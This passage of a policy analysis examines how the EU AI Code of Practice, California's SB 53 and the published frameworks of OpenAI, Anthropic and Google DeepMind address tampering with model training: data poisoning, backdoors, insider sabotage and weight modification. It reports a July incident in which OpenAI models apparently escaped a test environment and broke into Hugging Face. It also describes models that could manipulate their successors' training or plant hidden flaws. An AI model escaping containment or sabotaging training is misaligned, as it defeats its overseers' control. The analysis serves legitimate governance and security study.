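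Banerjee and Aarne describe four approaches to protecting a model's integrity: securing the training infrastructure, auditing the data, examining the finished model for signs of compromise, and monitoring its behaviour in use. The Code's listed measure corresponds only to the data audit. The other measures in Appendix 4 partly secure the infrastructure, but they focus on access to the weights. Banerjee and Aarne also call for tamper-proof logs of activity on training systems, which Appendix 4 does not require.

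Data checks are difficult to do well because, as Banerjee and Aarne point out, a few poisoned documents become harder to find by sampling or manual inspection as datasets grow. A company could examine a million documents in good faith and still miss the 250 that are poisoned.

The Code contains no standard for how thorough the check must be, and its drafts help to explain why. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) expanded the provisions of the first. The Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) left out key performance indicators, with a note that stakeholders should not expect any in the final version. The third draft had sixteen commitments for providers of models with systemic risk, while the final chapter has ten, which isn't necessarily weaker because drafters can merge commitments. But without performance indicators,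 a Signatory has no figure for how much data to examine or how little poisoned data it should be able to detect.

The objective is also mildly worded. Most objectives in Appendix 4.2 call for "prevention" of unauthorized access or copying, but this one calls for "reduction" of a risk, which even a mediocre check achieves to a small degree.

Appendix 4.4 is about insiders, so its sabotage objective doesn't clearly extend to an outsider who plants text on a public web page. The same check might find that text, but a company could argue that it has to run the check only on data its own staff can alter. This would be harder to argue if the company's Security Goal included web poisoners among the attackers it expects.

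Measure 3.1, which covers the background research that Signatories do when they analyse a systemic risk, is the only place where the chapter mentions data poisoning by name. The eight suggested methods include web searches, expert interviews and reviewing training data for "indications of data poisoning or tampering". Signatories must gather relevant information but can choose their methods, so a Signatory could comply with the measure without reviewing its data for poisoning. If it does conduct the review, it must use the findings to design its tests of the model, which could lead it to look for a particular backdoor.

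Measure 5.1 also mentions filtering and cleaning training data, this time as an example of a safety measure against undesirable behaviour. A good filter can remove planted data even if it was adopted for another purpose. But filtering is again only an example, and the drafters seem to have been thinking of bad data that nobody planted.

### The narrow and wide readings

On a narrow reading, Commitment 6 requires protection against leaks, intrusion and theft, plus one check on training data. On a broad reading, it requires protection against any attack that could create a systemic risk, including tampering at any stage of training. The text does not settle which reading is correct.

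The narrow reading relies on the list in Commitment 6: "unauthorised releases, unauthorised access, and/or model theft". The drafters could have left this list open with the word "including", which the glossary defines as introducing a non-exhaustive set that Signatories should treat as a minimum. They used the word for the attackers in Measure 6.1 but not here. The exemption for models weaker than a downloadable one also makes sense only if the danger is theft. The Code's list of possible sources of systemic risk includes "vulnerability to model exfiltration" but not vulnerability to tampering, though that list also includes poor infrastructure security and isn't exhaustive.

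The sabotage objective is hard to reconcile with this reading. An insider who sabotages a training run releases and steals nothing, and often has authorized access. If Commitment 6 covered only release, theft and unauthorized access, this mandatory objective would have no purpose. Measure 6.2 also counts against treating the objective as just a label for the one precaution the drafters added, the data check. It allows a Signatory to replace the check only with something that achieves the objective, so judging a substitute requires knowing what the objective means apart from the check. In ordinary English, "sabotage to model training and use" includes corrupting the training code, altering the reward signal and swapping the file that serves customers.

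The phrase "along the entire model lifecycle" gives the wide reading limited support, because it establishes that protection begins before release but doesn't specify what the protection is against. A company that encrypted every checkpoint from the first day of training would be protecting the model throughout its lifecycle, but only against theft.

Recital (i) of the Code gives more support to the wide reading. It requires readers to interpret every commitment "in light of the objective to assess and mitigate systemic risks", and stresses that this is especially important because AI develops so quickly. Tampering can create such risks. For example, all Signatories must assess the risk of loss of control, which means humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and a frontier model that secretly serves a hostile state is not reliably under its developer's direction.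 But the recital gives little support for covering tampering that only wastes money, such as sabotage that makes a model slow or bad at arithmetic. It is also easier to use the Code's purpose to justify a broad reading of a vague word than to justify adding a fourth item to a list of three.

The definition of "including" also gives the wide reading some support. Measure 6.2 requires appropriate security measures "including" those in Appendix 4, so the appendix is a minimum and a Signatory may have to do more. But the extra measures must still serve the purpose of Commitment 6. The definition therefore adds to what a company must do about threats the commitment covers, but it doesn't show that tampering is one of them.

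An intermediate reading seems most faithful to the text: Signatories must reduce the risk that insiders sabotage training or use, by any route, and checking data is the default way to do so. A Signatory that checked its data but ignored its training code would have a reasonable defence, because it had taken the only measure listed. The AI Office could answer that the glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for the purpose, and that checking data does nothing about corrupted code. It could also settle the question by issuing guidance, since recital (i) requires Signatories to read the chapter in accordance with AI Office guidance. The taskforce of Signatories that the AI Office chairs would be a sensible place to raise the question, since its job is to make the Code's application consistent.

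### Poisoning in Article 15 of the AI Act

Elsewhere in the AI Act, *Article 15* explicitly addresses the poisoning of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Paragraph 5 requires, where appropriate, security measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and "model poisoning", which means tampering with a pre-trained component that a developer uses in training.

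Article 55 doesn't name poisoning, but its requirement of an adequate level of cybersecurity probably covers it. Article 15 names poisoning and treats it as a cybersecurity problem, and it would be strange if "cybersecurity" covered poisoning for a recruitment tool but not for a frontier model. The same legislature wrote both articles, so the omission could be read as deliberate, but Article 55 is probably just less detailed, since it doesn't mention theft either.

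The Act therefore reaches further than the Code does on the narrow reading, and the Code expressly allows for this. One of its stated objectives is to guide companies in demonstrating compliance with the Act, "while recognising that adherence to the Code does not constitute conclusive evidence" of it. A Signatory could in principle follow every measure and still fall short of Article 55 by leaving its training code unprotected. In practice, the Commission would find it awkward to pursue a company for relying on a Code it had itself confirmed as adequate.

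Article 15 has a gap that is almost the reverse of the one in Appendix 4.4. Its general rule protects systems against "unauthorised third parties", a phrase that describes outsiders but fits the developer's own staff poorly. The sentence on poisoning doesn't repeat the phrase, so that sentence may cover insiders. The article applies much later than Article 55, from 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for the rest, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*.

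Many companies build high-risk systems by further training a general-purpose model. That model is arguably a pre-trained component, so the company would have to guard against poisoning that occurred before delivery. The company could do very little to check for it, since only the original developer has the records of the training run.

### The reference to RAND's report

Under Measure 7.3, a Signatory must describe to the AI Office how far its security measures align with international standards "or other relevant guidance". The Code's only example is the RAND report on securing model weights.

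That report, *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), covers theft thoroughly. It identifies about 38 ways to attack an AI company, estimates which kinds of attacker could carry out each, and defines five security levels, each meant to withstand more capable attackers than the one below. It recommends that companies plan for a comprehensive set of threats, with the plan "focused on preventing unauthorized access and theft of the model's weights". Its other urgent priorities include keeping copies of the weights in a few monitored places, giving fewer people access, hardening the software that reaches the weights, and adopting confidential computing.

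Most of these priorities have close counterparts in Appendix 4. The priorities do not include checking training data for tampering or controlling changes to training code, but several would still hinder a tamperer. For example, the insider threat programmes that Nevo and colleagues recommend could catch a saboteur as well as a thief. The isolated training networks they propose for the longer term would also keep many outsiders away from the code and data. These benefits are incidental. RAND (2026) extended the framework to the know-how behind models, which companies mainly want to keep secret.

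A Signatory could therefore report close alignment with the Code's example of good guidance while doing very little about tampering during training. The drafters don't deserve much blame for choosing that example, because Banerjee and Aarne found no equivalent guide to integrity.

### What the AI Office sees and what the public sees

Each Signatory gives the AI Office two main documents. The first is its framework, which describes in general terms how it manages systemic risks. The Signatory must provide an unredacted copy of the framework, and of each update, within five business days of approving it internally. The second is a Model Report, normally due by the time the Signatory puts a model on the market. The report may contain redactions only where national security laws require them. It can arrive up to 15 business days late if the Signatory has sent an interim report and the AI Office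 considers the Signatory to be acting in good faith.

The Model Report should show how a company handles tampering. It must contain the Security Goal, a description of every security measure in place and an explanation of how these meet the goal. If the company has replaced a listed measure, it must justify the substitute. The report must also include any available reports from outside security reviewers, as far as confidentiality obligations allow. The AI Office should be able to tell from this whether a company protects its training code or only checks its data. However, a company that follows the list exactly has no substitute to justify, so it never has to explain why a data check is enough.

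The public sees much less, because signatories publish only summaries of both documents, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. They may remove anything that would weaken their defences or reveal sensitive commercial information. Under SB 53, a large developer has to publish the framework itself, with redactions. Outsiders are therefore likely to learn more from the Californian document, but the European regulator can examine details that neither regime makes public.

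### When tampering is a reportable incident

Measure 9.3 sets deadlines for a first report to the AI Office when a model's involvement has led to a serious incident. Each deadline runs from when the Signatory becomes aware of that involvement, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the incident is enough.

| What happened | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
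| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of obligations protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

A "serious cybersecurity breach" includes "the (self-)exfiltration of model weights and cyberattacks". Self-exfiltration means a model copying its own weights out of the developer's control. There is a good argument that a break-in qualifies even if the intruder changes the weights without copying them. It is a cyberattack in any ordinary sense, and it may also be exfiltration, which the glossary defines as "access or transfer of weights" from secure storage by an unauthorized actor or the model itself. An intruder who opens a stored checkpoint and edits it has accessed the weights. Few engineers would call this exfiltration, but under recital (i) the glossary's definition takes priority.

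Measure 9.3 expressly includes theft of the weights by an outsider, so a model's "involvement" in a breach must be loose enough to cover a model that is the target. This weakens the objection that tampering doesn't count because the model's involvement has to have *led to* the breach. A company would have a better objection under the AI Act, whose definition of a serious incident lists harm to people, critical infrastructure, fundamental rights, property and the environment. The Code's glossary gives the Act's definitions priority if they conflict with its own, so a breach that has harmed nobody might not be a serious incident, even though the Code sets a deadline for it.

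Suppose the developer of the coding model from the discussion of SB 53 finds the backdoor before launch. If an intruder planted it, the developer should probably report it within five days. If an employee planted it from an ordinary work account, the case for reporting is much weaker, because the employee was authorized to reach the data and never accessed the weights. The event would then be at most a near miss, which the glossary defines as a serious incident that could have happened but did not. A near miss doesn't require its own report, but it can oblige a company to reassess its framework or to update its Model Report for a similar model already on the market, and the AI Office might learn of the backdoor that way.

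The duty to report is much clearer once the backdoor does harm. If criminals used it to steal $200 million from customers, the Code would require the developer to report the theft within 15 days because of the serious harm to property, or within five days if it involved a serious cyberattack. SB 53 would not require the developer to report it.

A company's first report need not explain how the backdoor got there. That comes later, in a root cause analysis covering the factors behind the model's harmful outputs and any failure of the company's defences. The company must submit its final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. According to Recital (j), relevant information may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a company notices a problem, so companies should record it beforehand. For a tampered model, the most useful record would be a history of who changed the data,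 the training code and the checkpoints, but the Code does not specifically require one.

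## OpenAI's framework for both regimes

OpenAI addresses both texts in one document of about twenty pages, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. It is the framework that SB 53 requires the company to publish, and it also serves as the public summary that the Code asks of a Signatory. OpenAI (2026) announced it on 28 May 2026 as an explanation of how its practices align with its legal obligations. The document is a useful record of how one large developer interprets the two texts, although a developer has an obvious interest in interpreting them as requiring little.

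The document is OpenAI's published framework in California and a summary of its fuller framework in Europe. OpenAI has to comply with the published framework in California, so if the document omits a control, the company probably hasn't promised that control there. In Europe, the fuller framework goes to the AI Office and may contain controls that the summary lacks.

### What the security section protects

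Section 3 of the framework covers security. OpenAI says its security programme protects assets including model weights, training data and customer data from "unauthorized access, disclosure, or compromise". This goes further than SB 53's clause, which doesn't mention training data. The list of assets doesn't include training code or reward signals, though OpenAI doesn't present it as complete. A later passage covers the physical security of the "hosting infrastructure".

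OpenAI's earlier wording was broader. In a February 2025 update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) described safeguards for its "research infrastructure", which included unreleased weights. That wording fits the training pipeline better than a list of assets does, but the update described past investments and was not binding.

SB 53's phrase "unauthorized modification" doesn't appear in section 3. The nearest equivalents are "compromise" and a sentence about maintaining "the confidentiality, integrity, and availability of its critical assets", which are the three standard goals of information security. Since OpenAI counts training data as a critical asset, that sentence makes the integrity of training data a stated goal. Someone who changed the recorded answer in the toy model from 6 to 10 would damage that integrity, even without touching a checkpoint.

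This is some evidence that OpenAI takes a wide view of what needs protecting, but it isn't strong, because almost any company with a security certificate could have written the same sentence. The controls are more informative.

### Controls against a change

OpenAI sets out its controls in four groups, which follow parts 4.2 to 4.5 of the Code's Appendix 4 in order. Some controls, such as encryption, rate limits on access to the parameters and restrictions on outgoing connections, mainly hinder copying. The rest could prevent or reveal a change to the parameters.

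| Control | Use against tampering | Use during training |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-factor login and multi-party approval for weights | Stops one person from editing a checkpoint alone | Covers saved checkpoints; data and code not mentioned |
| Logging and continuous monitoring of weights | Could reveal an edit or a model swap | Covers saved checkpoints; data and code not mentioned |
| Limits on access through software, with regular reviews | Keeps unauthorized staff away from the weights | Probably, though the training program needs access of its own |
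| Physical access controls and inspections | Protects the machines | Yes, if "hosting infrastructure" includes training machines |
| Staff screening and training | Makes a hostile insider less likely | Yes |
| Monitoring for anomalous activity | Could reveal changes to data or code too | Yes; no stage specified |
| Audits, penetration tests and red teaming | Finds weak controls, though not altered weights | No stage specified |

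Multi-party approval is the most valuable of these, but OpenAI lists it as a control on access. If a second person approves an engineer's access to a checkpoint for a legitimate reason, the approver may never see what the engineer writes to it. OpenAI doesn't mention comparing a file's hash with that of an approved version, which would catch such an edit in a finished model. It also doesn't mention approval for changes to training code, so nothing specific would stop someone from raising the toy model's step size from 0.05 to 0.15.

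The framework's most telling omission is in its coverage of insider threats. It has recognizable counterparts to three of the four objectives in Appendix 4.4 of the Code: background checks, staff training and sandboxes. It lacks the check on training data that the Code includes under the fourth objective, which concerns sabotage.

OpenAI may well check its data even though the framework doesn't mention it. The company calls its list "non-exhaustive", and the fuller version for the AI Office may include the check. Redaction under SB 53 is a less likely explanation, because a developer has to describe any redaction and the framework mentions none. But the public can't learn from this document whether OpenAI checks its data, and California's Attorney General would struggle to use the document to hold the company to a check that isn't in it.

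### Stage of training and strength of promise

Weights in training are unreleased, so the controls on unreleased weights should apply from the first checkpoint. In the introduction, however, OpenAI writes that the "risk assessment and mitigation processes described here" apply to models it has deployed externally, and in some cases internally. If that limited the security section too, the controls would often begin only after training.

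The sentence probably refers to section 2, which has almost the same words in its title. If it does cover security, the framework would protect the unreleased weights of models already in service, which makes sense only if OpenAI uses "unreleased" to mean "unpublished". Either way, the framework uses SB 53's definition of a frontier model, so it has the same difficulty with checkpoints from before a run passes 10^26 operations.

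OpenAI words all the controls as descriptions, such as "Access is tightly managed." It uses the word "commits" in section 7, but only about keeping the framework up to date. The descriptive wording matters less under SB 53 than it otherwise might, because the law requires a large developer to comply with its framework. Having written that multi-party approval protects its weights, OpenAI could hardly drop the practice and argue that it had only been describing how things stood in May. Other passages would be much harder for the state to enforce. It would be hard to prove that access was not "tightly" managed, and OpenAI can't really break a statement that it "may" monitor and log the granting of access.

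### Incidents and loss of control

OpenAI has separate response plans for AI safety incidents and cybersecurity incidents, and it doesn't specify which would apply to altered weights. It expects to learn of safety incidents through automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators, the press and reviews of activity on and off its platform. It then investigates each incident's root cause, scope and impact.

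This procedure would be sensible for the coding model whose post-training examples someone had altered. An engineer could escalate the discovery, and investigators assessing its scope should check whether other models had learned from the same examples. They would need a history of changes to the data, though, and the only detailed logs in the framework concern the weights. OpenAI reports an incident externally if the law or a voluntary commitment requires it, or if the company thinks it advisable, so outsiders might never hear of this one. The framework therefore doesn't fill the reporting gap that SB 53 leaves for harmless tampering.

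The framework's part on loss of control defines the danger much as the Code does, and that definition would cover a model with a secret loyalty. But OpenAI lists only causes within the model itself, such as misalignment (aims or behaviour at odds with what people intend), deception and self-improvement, and its list doesn't include someone planting the loyalty.

OpenAI comes close to addressing unauthorized modification when it ranks models by capability. The second of its three tiers for loss of control includes a model that can "insert subtle flaws or hidden vulnerabilities that survive expert review". If OpenAI used such a model to write the training code for its successor, the model could tamper with that code. The framework treats this capability as a reason to assess the model carefully, but doesn't connect it with the protection of weights or training data.

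### The stricter document

The controls missing from the framework partly appear in OpenAI's older policy on dangerous capabilities, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Its second version dates from April 2025, before either legal text was final. It lists the security practices required for models with "High" capability, meaning those that could significantly increase existing risks of severe harm.

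One of these practices is change management, which requires OpenAI to ensure that any change to systems, applications or infrastructure is "properly authorized, documented, tested, and approved" before it takes effect. More than one person should approve changes to critical infrastructure, and the company should keep full records and be able to restore an earlier state. If training code counts as a system or application, as it should, this requirement would cover the altered step size. Other practices that would help include security reviews of code, separation of duties among staff, and vetting of third-party software libraries.

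Training data fits less easily, since a set of examples isn't a system, an application or infrastructure in the ordinary sense. The list doesn't include a check for poisoned data, and the threat analysis it calls for covers access to models and their misuse. Another appendix covers the possibility that a model might cause harm through "subversion by an adversary", but its remedies mostly involve testing and supervising the finished model.

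It is also unclear how firmly these practices bind OpenAI. They are in an appendix of "illustrative" safeguards, though OpenAI introduces this part with "We will require". AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the new version clearly better than the old one but "underspecified". It said the sections on safeguards generally don't address the level of assurance, so the document "isn't much of a commitment". That objection is fair for the requirement that access be "strictly limited", but less so for the rule on multi-person approval, which an auditor could test.

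For SB 53, the bigger problem is that OpenAI names only the newer document as its Californian framework. That document refers readers to Appendix B of the older one for details of deployment governance, but not to Appendix C for security practices. The statute therefore probably doesn't require OpenAI to follow the change-management rule. The state could point to OpenAI's statement that the two documents "together describe OpenAI's practices", but describing practices falls short of incorporating one document into the other.

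OpenAI may have left change management out because it thinks the law doesn't require it. There is some support for this, since OpenAI presents the Preparedness Framework as covering, among other things, practices that go beyond the law. But OpenAI may have just wanted a short public document, or its lawyers may have preferred not to make precise promises enforceable.

### Changes since May

There is little sign that OpenAI has revised the newer framework. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' published terms, recorded only formatting changes to the framework's web page in early September. This is weak evidence that the framework is unchanged, because it is a separate file. OpenAI has promised to publish any material update within 30 days, with its reasons.

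OpenAI said on 18 August that it was rewriting the older framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The 2025 version still seemed to be in force on 1 September, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* linked to it and announced that Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. That version specifies security practices only for the level below Critical.

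OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes new controls that plainly apply during training, including stronger isolation of programs that run code written by a model, fewer standing privileges and better security logs. Automated monitors also watch models for unauthorized access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards during reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power that the monitored models use to produce their outputs.

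A model that tried to rewrite the program scoring its answers should trigger such an alert, but an engineer who made the same change by hand probably would not, because the monitoring covers models. The cut in standing privileges would hinder the engineer more than the monitoring would.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) has the same emphasis. The company now thinks frontier models should be trained without live internet access, to contain them. This should also make it harder for outsiders to reach the machines and change something, but it doesn't protect against a poisoned web page that OpenAI collected earlier.

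### The proposal to amend SB 53

On 21 August 2026, OpenAI's global affairs team asked California in a LinkedIn post to strengthen SB 53. The post followed a July incident in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the two main requests. OpenAI wants the law to make developers monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that could get past a third party's security and expose its confidential information. It also wants the law to require stronger cybersecurity "throughout the model-development lifecycle", specifically to stop frontier models from getting round a developer's own security controls.

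Someone arguing for a narrow reading of SB 53 could cite OpenAI's second request. They could argue that OpenAI wouldn't need to ask for protection throughout development if the clause on unreleased weights already covered all of it. The July incident gives this argument some support. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, citing Politico, reports that the incident fell outside the law's disclosure and enforcement rules.

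The inference is weak, however, because one can strengthen a protection that already exists. Whatever stages SB 53 covers, it leaves much to strengthen, since it requires developers to describe their security but sets no minimum. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) notes that the law already requires companies to describe how they protect models from theft or tampering, and presents the proposal as going "beyond just reporting". Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados tras el incidente* similarly points out that developers must already assess the risk of a model evading oversight during internal use. On this view, OpenAI wants a stronger duty at a stage the law already covers.

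The request also addresses a different danger from the clause on weights, which is about people or systems that change a model without permission. OpenAI is worried about models that get around its controls. The two dangers overlap when a model alters its own checkpoint or training code, but not when an engineer changes a reward signal, and an amendment in OpenAI's words would add little protection against that. OpenAI's opinion of the statute also doesn't settle what the statute means, especially since the company's public affairs staff published that opinion eleven months after the Governor signed the law.

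### OpenAI's motives

Critics have mostly asked why OpenAI made the proposal. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that stricter rules could create a "moat" around established companies, because newer ones would struggle to pay for the required staff and monitoring. OpenAI had argued in 2025 that early-stage teams often can't absorb the compliance costs that large firms can. Kimura added that the protections might still be needed.

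The monitoring overhead makes the cost argument plausible. But only developers above SB 53's revenue threshold have to publish a framework, so the new duties would keep out few start-ups unless they also applied to developers below the threshold.

The Next Web collects several other reactions. Pranav Dixit of Business Insider observed that OpenAI gets to advertise how good its unreleased models are at hacking and then take credit for slowing them down. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, criticised the industry more broadly: "You can't complain about an irresponsible AI race while fighting commonsense guardrails". Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode found OpenAI's claim to support SB 53 "a little funny" given its earlier behaviour, but he welcomed the request because the idea that a model can be dangerous before release is new to policymakers.

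OpenAI announced on 18 August, three days before the proposal, that it already required monitoring of its more capable models in training. The Next Web overlooks this when it remarks that OpenAI hasn't said whether it will do such monitoring if the amendments fail. OpenAI could still drop the practice, which is a reason to require it by law.

According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, OpenAI says it aims to "raise the safety and security bar across the industry". In September OpenAI argued that technical work inside individual companies will not be enough without shared standards. This argument is reasonable, since a company that pays for expensive safeguards has a legitimate interest in its rivals paying too, but it does not rule out the commercial motive that Kimura describes.

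OpenAI did change its position, though press accounts sometimes overstate the change. Diario TI points out that the letter OpenAI sent to Governor Newsom in August 2025 didn't name SB 53. In the letter, Lehane (2025), the company's chief global affairs officer, suggested that OpenAI might be the first to sign up to a "California Approach" based on existing safety standards. According to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, he also asked the Governor to treat developers as compliant with California's requirements if they signed the EU Code. OpenAI could then have met its Californian obligations by signing the Code, whose main security commitment doesn't mention modification.

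## What Anthropic and Google DeepMind published

Anthropic wrote a new document for regulators and kept its older safety policy voluntary. OpenAI did much the same five months later. Google DeepMind revised its one existing framework. The difference matters because SB 53 requires a company to follow its framework but not everything else it publishes, and Anthropic discusses tampering with training at some length in documents outside its SB 53 framework.

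### Anthropic's compliance framework

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, thirteen days before SB 53 took effect. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) called Anthropic the first major AI company to detail how it would comply. Anthropic's announcement said the framework would serve "SB 53 and other regulatory requirements". The framework covers cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; AI sabotage; and loss of control. It also covers "how we protect model weights".

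That phrase is the announcement's only reference to weights, and it could mean preventing theft, alteration or both. SB 53's clause names both modification and transfer, so a framework that dealt only with theft would cover half of it. Anthropic endorsed the bill and presumably knows its wording. But the announcement summarizes the framework by topic, so readers can't tell whether Anthropic promises a second approval for every change to a checkpoint or only reasonable care. The announcement doesn't mention training data, training code or human insiders.

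"AI sabotage" comes closest to interference with training. Anthropic uses the term for sabotage by a model, not by an employee. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary safety policy, describes AI systems that AI companies use so extensively that the systems could "manipulate how their successor systems are trained". A model that rewrote the program scoring its successor's answers would fit this description. If the compliance framework uses the term in the same sense, it covers an AI system that tampers with training but not an engineer who makes the same edit. The Code's sabotage objective is wider in this respect, because the Code counts both people and AI systems as insiders.

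In a later summary of the framework on its Transparency Hub, updated on 23 July 2026, Anthropic adds harmful manipulation to the list of risks. The list now matches the four risks that the EU Code singles out, so the "other regulatory requirements" probably include the Code. Anthropic may have revised the framework or just described it more fully.

According to the same page, Anthropic's models are protected by "two-party controls", checks on each user's access and multi-factor authentication. Two-party control helps against a lone insider if the second person approves the first person's changes and not only the login. The statement appears in a passage about security during external testing, on a page about voluntary commitments, so it doesn't establish that the compliance framework contains the same promise.

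### The Responsible Scaling Policy

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic calls the policy voluntary and says it will use separate documents where the law has additional or different requirements, naming SB 53 in a footnote.

For each level of AI capability, the policy sets out the mitigations Anthropic plans to adopt itself and those it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it can't commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally. Both sets address tampering, but the recommendations do so more directly.

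The strongest recommendations apply once AI can automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams. Anthropic's working test is whether a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. A developer should then be able to make a strong argument that access to its models would not significantly help even a malicious insider cause a catastrophe. The argument has to cover "unauthorized modification of models", and the controls should bind everyone "up to and including the company's CEO". The developer should also argue that nobody has deliberately or accidentally trained its models to have dangerous goals, or that the models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own for some other reason.

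This covers a secret loyalty much more clearly than SB 53 or the Code does. But it is advice to an industry, and it applies only at a very high level of capability. Anthropic also mentions modification at a lower threshold, for models that could help create novel chemical or biological weapons. For those models it recommends security roughly in line with the fourth of RAND's five levels, which RAND designed with theft in mind.

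Anthropic's own plan includes what it calls an "eyes on everything" state, in which the company would keep central logs of all critical AI development activities and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by human or AI insiders. It would also search for training processes or data that conflict with Claude's Constitution, the public document describing the values and behaviour Anthropic wants Claude models to have. Such logs could help investigators distinguish the three identical files in the toy model. The policy ties this plan to the same high threshold, though Anthropic has already started work on it.

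For less capable models, Anthropic plans to maintain or improve a set of protections called ASL-3, which it activated in May 2025. In its report on them, Anthropic lists change management, two-party authorization and limits on outgoing data as ways of protecting the weights. The first two could also stop an unapproved edit, although the standard behind these protections concerned theft. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a critique of the company, quotes an earlier version of the policy, under which Anthropic would evaluate whether it was "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". That version covered basic insider risk but excluded sophisticated insiders and those working for a state.

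The policy also requires Risk Reports every three to six months, which explain why Anthropic thinks the risks of its models are acceptable, including the risk that a model sabotages the company's work. The first report, published in February 2026, has a section on notable security controls, but Anthropic presents it as part of implementing the voluntary policy.

### Anthropic's roadmap and a check it stopped running

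The policy also requires a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals with target dates. In the 19 October 2026 version, Anthropic says its security work aims to prevent "theft, sabotage and/or manipulation of our AI models". Two of the goals cover interference with training.

By January 2027, Anthropic aims to have the central records that "eyes on everything" requires, partly to ensure that no insider, attacker or AI model has manipulated its model training. By July 2027, it aims to complete a "strong majority" of a list of improvements that would harden its systems against attempts to compromise its weights and training. The list isn't public. Anthropic redacts parts of the roadmap, partly to avoid helping attackers.

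In a third project, Anthropic has built a working prototype that checks whether the outputs of its production systems come from a specific set of weights. This could reveal that someone had swapped the copy of a model that serves customers, but not that the approved weights already contained a backdoor. While building the prototype, Anthropic began cryptographically signing all its internal token traffic, which has caught one rare, harmless fault.

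According to the October update, Anthropic has also retired a goal under which it checked whether a representative sample of its post-training data and rewards agreed with the Constitution. Anthropic had stopped running the check routinely because the check found nothing that existing reviews weren't already catching. It recently repeated the check on a sample of training data, which again flagged nothing.

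Dropping a redundant check is reasonable, and the reviews that made it redundant presumably continue. But the check covered rewards, which the Code's data check leaves out. Its clean result is also weak evidence against tampering, because a reviewer checking for conflicts with the Constitution might mistake the examples that taught the coding model to write a hidden security hole for ordinary buggy code.

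### Whether these promises bind Anthropic

SB 53 probably does not make the promises in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy or roadmap binding. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it said the bill would hold developers accountable for "the commitments made in their frameworks", with monetary penalties. Anthropic has since designated its compliance framework as the one that applies under SB 53 and stated that the Responsible Scaling Policy is voluntary.

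The opposing argument relies on the statute's definition of a framework, which depends on a document's contents, not its title. The Responsible Scaling Policy arguably fits that definition, and Anthropic acknowledges that the policy "may serve some regulatory requirements". If a company could choose which of its safety policies counted, it could put vague promises in the binding document and precise ones elsewhere.

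That is a weakness in SB 53, but it doesn't make every safety policy a framework. Requiring companies to comply with all their other policies too would penalize them for publishing more than the law requires, which would be odd for an act meant to increase transparency. The duty would still cover a promise in another policy if the compliance framework incorporates it by reference.

Even if the roadmap were binding, the Attorney General would have little to enforce, because Anthropic describes its goals as "not hard commitments" and reserves the right to change them. It has already moved one target date from May to September 2026.

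Anthropic published its reasons for retiring the check but not the date when it stopped running it regularly, so outsiders can't tell how long the public description was out of date. SB 53's 30-day deadline for publishing material changes would limit such a delay. In its December announcement, Anthropic praised SB 53 for ensuring that developers can't quietly abandon their commitments, but that protection applies only to commitments that developers put in the binding document.

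Anthropic has also argued for broader legal duties. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* names training infrastructure alongside model weights as a target for attackers and proposes that developers secure their "whole development environment" against threats from outside and inside. A legislative proposal Anthropic published in June 2026 would count a deliberate, malicious and unauthorized modification of weights as a critical safety incident. Like OpenAI's proposal, these proposals are weak evidence of what SB 53 already requires.

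### Google's single framework

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is version 3.1 of a document first published in May 2024. It is dated 17 April 2026 and was still the latest version listed on the company's website in July. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a staff member of the research organization GovAI, notes that Google doesn't appear to have written a separate compliance framework. The author tentatively welcomes this, because the GovAI team thought it unnecessary for Anthropic and OpenAI to have separate ones.

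Version 3.1 is the obvious candidate for Google's SB 53 framework, although Google doesn't say so in the document. Google is almost certainly a large frontier developer and so would have to publish one. The commentary also notes that the document now refers to "Google" instead of "Google DeepMind", which would suit a text that creates duties for the whole company. If version 3.1 is the SB 53 framework, Google's public statements about tampering are in the document that California can enforce.

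Google added those statements after version 3.0, which it published on 22 September 2025, a week before Governor Newsom signed SB 53. In the corresponding passages of version 3.0 (Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework*, 2025), the security measures protect only against exfiltration. In version 3.1 they protect against "the exfiltration or unauthorized modification of model weights", and Google mentions both threats together in several other places.

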